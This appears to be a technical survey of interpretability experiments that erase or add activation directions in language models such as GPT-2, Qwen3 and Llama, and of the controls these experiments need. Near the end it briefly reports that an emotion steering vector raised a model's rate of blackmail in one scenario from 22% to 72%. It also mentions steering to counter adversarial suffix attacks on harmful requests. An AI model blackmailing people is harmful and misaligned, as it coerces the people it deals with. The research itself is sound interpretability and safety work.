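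To find out, researchers change the activation while the model is running and check the output. Erasing removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and steering adds to it. For an activation a and a direction v of length 1, the formulas are

erasing: a′ = a − ((a − m) · v) v

steering: a′ = a + α n v

Here m is a reference point, such as the average activation, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the steering strength. If v = (0.6, 0.8), a = (5, 0) and m = (0, 0), the score a · v is 3. Erasing gives (3.2, −2.4), whose score is 0. Steering with n = 5 and α = 0.2 gives (5.6, 0.8), whose score is 4.

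### Erasing gender

An early experiment on gender in GPT-2 shows that erasing a direction can mislead, because information about the concept can remain in the activations. The experimenter trained a linear classifier on activations from the middle of the model to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, then erased the direction it found. GPT-2's output hardly changed, and a new classifier still sorted the sentences with 90% accuracy, down from 95%.

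Another, adversarial method trains the erasure and the classifier against each other to find the direction whose removal most hurts the classifier, even after the classifier adjusts. Erasing this direction reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" fitted better. The directions found by the two methods had a cosine of 0.6. Ravfogel and colleagues developed both methods. They started work on the adversarial one hoping to prove that the classifier method was optimal, but found that it was not optimal for classification.

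The experimenter first explained the result the wrong way round because two plots had swapped titles. The corrected plots showed that the classifier's direction separated the groups most cleanly, while the groups differed by a large amount along the adversarial direction. This removed the puzzle of why GPT-2 would ignore the largest differences. The experimenter later found a fuller explanation, involving the difference in means, in 2022 work by Haghighatkhah and colleagues.

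The same effect appears in an invented example with two-entry vectors. Texts about women average (1, 3) and texts about men average (−1, −3). Within each group, the two entries vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. The best classifier gives more weight to the first entry because it is less noisy, so its direction is (3, 1). The difference in means points along (1, 3), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, as in GPT-2.

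| Direction erased | Average for women | Average for men | Best accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | 99.8% |
| Classifier, (3, 1) | (−0.8, 2.4) | (0.8, −2.4) | 96% |
| Difference in means, (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% |

Erasing the classifier's direction leaves the groups 80% as far apart as before, so later layers can still use most of the difference. Erasing the difference in means removes all of it. An erasure that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, especially if the direction came from a classifier. The model may also have a second copy of the information, or recover it from earlier tokens through attention.

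An erasure that has an effect can also mislead. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, the adversarial method found a direction along which activations were extremely large, and erasing it damaged the model's output on every topic. Researchers should therefore also erase random directions along which activations vary about as much, and test the model on tasks unrelated to the concept.

### Does steering add the concept or its vocabulary?

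If adding a direction for admitting an error makes a model write "sorry" more often, the direction affects the model's output, but it may only be making that word more likely.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested 20 concept pairs, some of which steered well and some badly. For each pair, they chose the 20 words most characteristic of the concept's stories, leaving out 68 common words such as "the", and counted them in Qwen3-8B's output.

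| Steering strength α | Share of characteristic words | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

The last increase in steering strength added more characteristic words than the first two combined, but it raised the score by only 0.02. This is partly because the score also counts fluency and relevance, which suffer under strong steering. Across the 20 pairs, the increase in characteristic words had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the steering score. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that more of these words doesn't by itself mean a better response. With so few pairs, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong.

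The steering examples give mixed evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, steered toward helplessness, wrote about social mobility that "Those born into poverty rarely rise above it", which expresses the concept without naming it. Steering toward casualness instead produced a post that called new food "a thrilling adventure" and read like an advertisement. A separate test in seven languages used much stronger steering. At the two higher strengths, the judge gave any credit for only one of 20 concepts, using the first person, and that output had degenerated into repeating "I".

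In November 2026, Gangloff reported cases where the internal score moved but the text hardly changed. Gangloff added vectors for mathematical concepts to two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, while they answered questions such as how many seconds there are in a week. Gangloff then ran each finished text through the unsteered model and scored it on the same vector, so the added vector could not inflate the score directly. A judge model compared steered and unsteered texts without knowing which was which. To calibrate both measures, Gangloff inserted into unsteered texts real sentences that were about the concept but did not name it.

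| Change to the text | Internal score (standard deviations) | Judge's verdict (0 = no difference) |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted sentence | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Steering at α = 0.55 | +0.21 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

Steering raised the internal score more than a real sentence did, but the judge found no more of the concept in the steered texts. So they must contain something, possibly wording, that the vector responds to but the judge doesn't recognise as the concept. When Gangloff steered very strongly with vectors made by subtracting generic mathematical texts, 94% of the words in the output were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore".

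Steering did affect vocabulary in texts that were already about a related concept. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Gangloff took texts about a narrow concept and added the vector for a broader one that includes it. The broader concept's name went from 0.51 to 0.73 occurrences per 100 words at α = 0.55, but the judge did not find that the texts were more about that concept.

Gangloff explains the weak effect by comparing each concept vector with the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the two was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. With a cosine of 0.01, a concept vector has to be 100 times as strong as that direction to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths. For emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09. Gangloff suggests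 that emotional texts differ in tone, which affects many of the words that could come next, whereas the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective that would fit any concept.

If this is right, a direction can detect its concept well but fail to steer the model. Steering with an emotion direction may also work partly because the direction makes the model more likely to output the emotion's name.

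### Steering toward a single word

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) deliberately targeted individual words. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they gave the model a word-guessing game with clues for "bank" ("money, finance, teller, account") in some prompts and clues for "treasury" ("money, finance, bonds, reserve") in others. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt, taken at the last token, where the model is about to guess the word.

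They tested 15 target words on unfinished sentences, with a judge rating the shift toward the target from 0 to 2. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Sentence calls for | Score |
|---|---|
| The target word ("bank") | 1.28 |
| The source word ("treasury") | 0.66 |
| An unrelated word | 0.18 |

The middle row is the most informative because sentences in the first row already lead to the target word without steering. The vectors were selective and did little damage to unrelated text. A vector made by subtracting the words' input embeddings scored only 0.43 on the first-row sentences and damaged unrelated text much more.

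Wang and colleagues describe their vectors as steering word senses, and some of the results fit that description. A vector averaged over several source words also worked on related words that weren't in the average, such as "mortgage". But the goal was to produce one particular word. Since a direction designed for a single word can steer selectively and fluently, such steering can't establish that a direction represents a broader concept.

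### Controls for steering

Steering a model strongly enough along any direction changes its output, so a steering test needs to compare the concept direction with other directions. Scherbakov and colleagues steered against safety-related directions, such as one for generating harmful content, to counter attacks that append apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the average harmfulness score of the responses from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same strength reduced it to 0.377, a drop about a third as large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the concept directions reduced the score from 0.340 to 0.201, and the random ones reduced it only to 0.332.

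The August 2026 audit of 17 models by Wu and colleagues used a fuller set of controls. To steer toward Paris, they used the difference between the model's mean activations on sentences about Paris and on neutral sentences. They then measured how much adding this direction raised the log-probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo. A concept passed only if its own direction raised this relative log-probability, the other concept's direction lowered it, and random directions did neither.

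Wu and colleagues also standardised the steering strength by making every added vector the same fraction of the activation's length. A common practice is to add the raw difference in means multiplied by a fixed number. Across the Qwen3 models, the length of that difference ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, so the same multiplier changed the activations by a different proportion in each model. With a fixed multiplier, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew.

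Finally, they chose the layer and strength on some of the concepts and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of concepts that passed in five Qwen3 models:

| Layer and strength | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The two rows come from somewhat different procedures, so individual figures are not directly comparable. Still, steering could appear to collapse in larger models with the fixed setting, while choosing the setting on held-out data gave fairly steady results. Every model did best at about 80% of its depth, whereas the setting fixed by hand was two thirds.

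With these controls, the steering effect was still reliably above zero in all five Qwen3 models and in five larger models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The apparent growth with model size disappeared, although the data don't rule out a moderate increase. Wu and colleagues also fixed single neurons at a high value, but this damaged the output instead of producing the concept, even for the neurons that responded most selectively to it.

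These controls are strong evidence that the models use the directions. But the test measures only the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", so a direction that only raised the probability of the word "Paris" could pass every control.

### Looking for a matching feature

Another approach is to split a steering vector into sparse autoencoder features. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reasoned that if the vector represents a concept, the feature for that concept should rank highly. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. The features that did align with the vectors mostly concerned formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effect on behaviour were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

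This could mean that steering works through something other than the concept, and the formatting features would fit the evidence that directions absorb the format of the texts used to make them. But the sparse autoencoder may be the problem instead. Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence that autoencoders fail to find a model's true features. The feature labels can also be unreliable. In AXBENCH, which supplied some of Shukla's concepts, features chosen by their labels detected concepts much less well than features chosen with training examples. If a test checks the wrong feature, it will fail even when the steering vector is good.

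The formatting result has the same weakness, because an autoencoder without a good feature for a concept can only represent the vector with the features it has. One could check the test by making steering vectors from texts that strongly activate a known feature. If the test couldn't recover that feature either, its failure on other vectors would be weak evidence about them.

### The same direction in different contexts

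In October 2026, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined why a direction steers well in one context and badly in another. They measured a concept by the total probability of words that occurred only in texts expressing it. For a small push, the change in this probability is approximately

σ(Δz) · σ(r) · corr(r, Δz)

Here Δz is the change in each token's logit, the number that the model exponentiates to get a probability, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The factors have the following meanings:

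- Capacity, σ(Δz), is how much the push changes the output at all.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), is how much room the context leaves for the concept's words.
- Alignment, corr(r, Δz), is whether the push favours those words over others.

Suppose "large" is the only word for the concept, and a push raises its logit by 0.1 and leaves every other logit unchanged. If "large" has a probability of 20%, the formula gives an increase of 0.1 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. If its probability is 0.1%, the same push adds only about 0.01 percentage points.

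Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the direction suppress its own concept. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. This may be why Gangloff's vectors made a concept's name appear more often only in texts where the concept was already relevant.

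The researchers also calculated the direction that would best promote a concept in each context. Directions for the same concept usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with one another. A direction moved to a different context had only 10–40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction, with the lowest values in early layers.

A small example shows how much the position can matter:

> Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is

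Adding a "green" direction at the word "green" changed the final prediction 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last word. The model's output was more sensitive to changes at the last word, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

These results don't show that a model represents a concept differently in every context. The measure is the probability of particular words, and grammar limits which words can come next. After "a very", a size direction has to promote an adjective, and after "the sheer", a noun such as "size". The best direction for promoting size words could therefore change even if the representation of size stayed the same.

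The same framework helps explain why linear probes steer badly. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the unrestricted probes had learned therefore helped detect the concept but had little influence on the output.

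### How strongly the model reacts to a push

In a perturbation test, researchers rotate an activation in an early layer by a few degrees toward a direction and measure how much the activation near the end of the model changes. They don't have to choose words for the concept. Small rotations usually have little effect because later layers dampen them, but beyond a certain angle the effect grows quickly.

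In preliminary tests on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, difference-in-means directions reached this point at much smaller angles than random directions did. The difference-in-means directions ran from male to female, English to Mandarin, and Python to Haskell. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated texts, which are a stricter control than arbitrary directions. Sparse autoencoder features mostly behaved like random directions.

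A follow-up on six model families mixed pairs of directions, such as gender and wealth. Let x and y be the amounts of rotation along the two directions, each as a fraction of the angle at which that direction takes effect alone. The mixtures took effect roughly where

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If the model responded only to the overall size of a push, p would be 2. A higher p means the model is more sensitive to the original directions than to mixtures of them. The average p was 2.42 for difference-in-means directions and 2.05 for differences between random texts. The gap is statistically clear but modest. Compared with p = 2, an equal mixture needs about 6% more rotation at p = 2.42 and about 1% more at p = 2.05. Autoencoder features averaged 2.28 in this test, so the evidence on whether models treat them specially is mixed.

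A strong reaction shows that later layers are sensitive to the gender direction, but it doesn't show what they use it for. The follow-up made its gender direction from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", which differ in both the person's gender and the pronoun, so a direction that recorded only the pronoun might produce the same reaction.

### What an intervention can settle

With suitable controls, erasing and steering can show that a direction affects the output, but they can't show on their own that it does so by representing the concept's meaning. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports an example from three models that judged whether arithmetic was correct. A small set of directions could turn their wrong judgements into right ones, but these directions represented the answer the model was going to give, not the true answer. On new examples, a probe on them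 predicted the model's own answer perfectly and the true answer no better than chance.

Steering can work without directly promoting the words of the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that function vectors can steer with over 90% accuracy even when comparing them with the unembeddings gives an incoherent list of words. But these vectors can still depend on wording in a broader sense, since Opiełka and colleagues found that they work best when the prompt has the same format as the prompts they were extracted from.

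To tell whether steering changes a response's meaning or only its vocabulary, researchers need to score the response without its cue words. They could replace the concept's characteristic words with neutral ones in both steered and unsteered responses, much as Scherbakov and colleagues did with their stories, and ask a judge which response expresses the concept more. They could use random directions and a direction made to promote a single word as controls. If the concept direction still had a clear advantage, promoting the characteristic words could not fully explain its effect. Scherbakov and colleagues report no such steering scores.

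Researchers can also measure the effect on the model's actions. Gangloff reports that Sofroniew and colleagues raised a model's rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22% to 72% by adding an emotion vector. This is better evidence than a count of emotion words, because a model can use emotional words without blackmailing anyone. The vector could still have worked indirectly, by making the model write emotional words that then influenced its decision.

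Researchers could test a size direction with questions that have numerical answers, which would avoid size adjectives. They could steer toward "large" at the word "box" and ask how many people it takes to carry the box and how many such boxes fit in a van. If the direction makes the model treat the box as larger, the first number should go up and the second should go down. A direction that only promotes big numbers would raise both.
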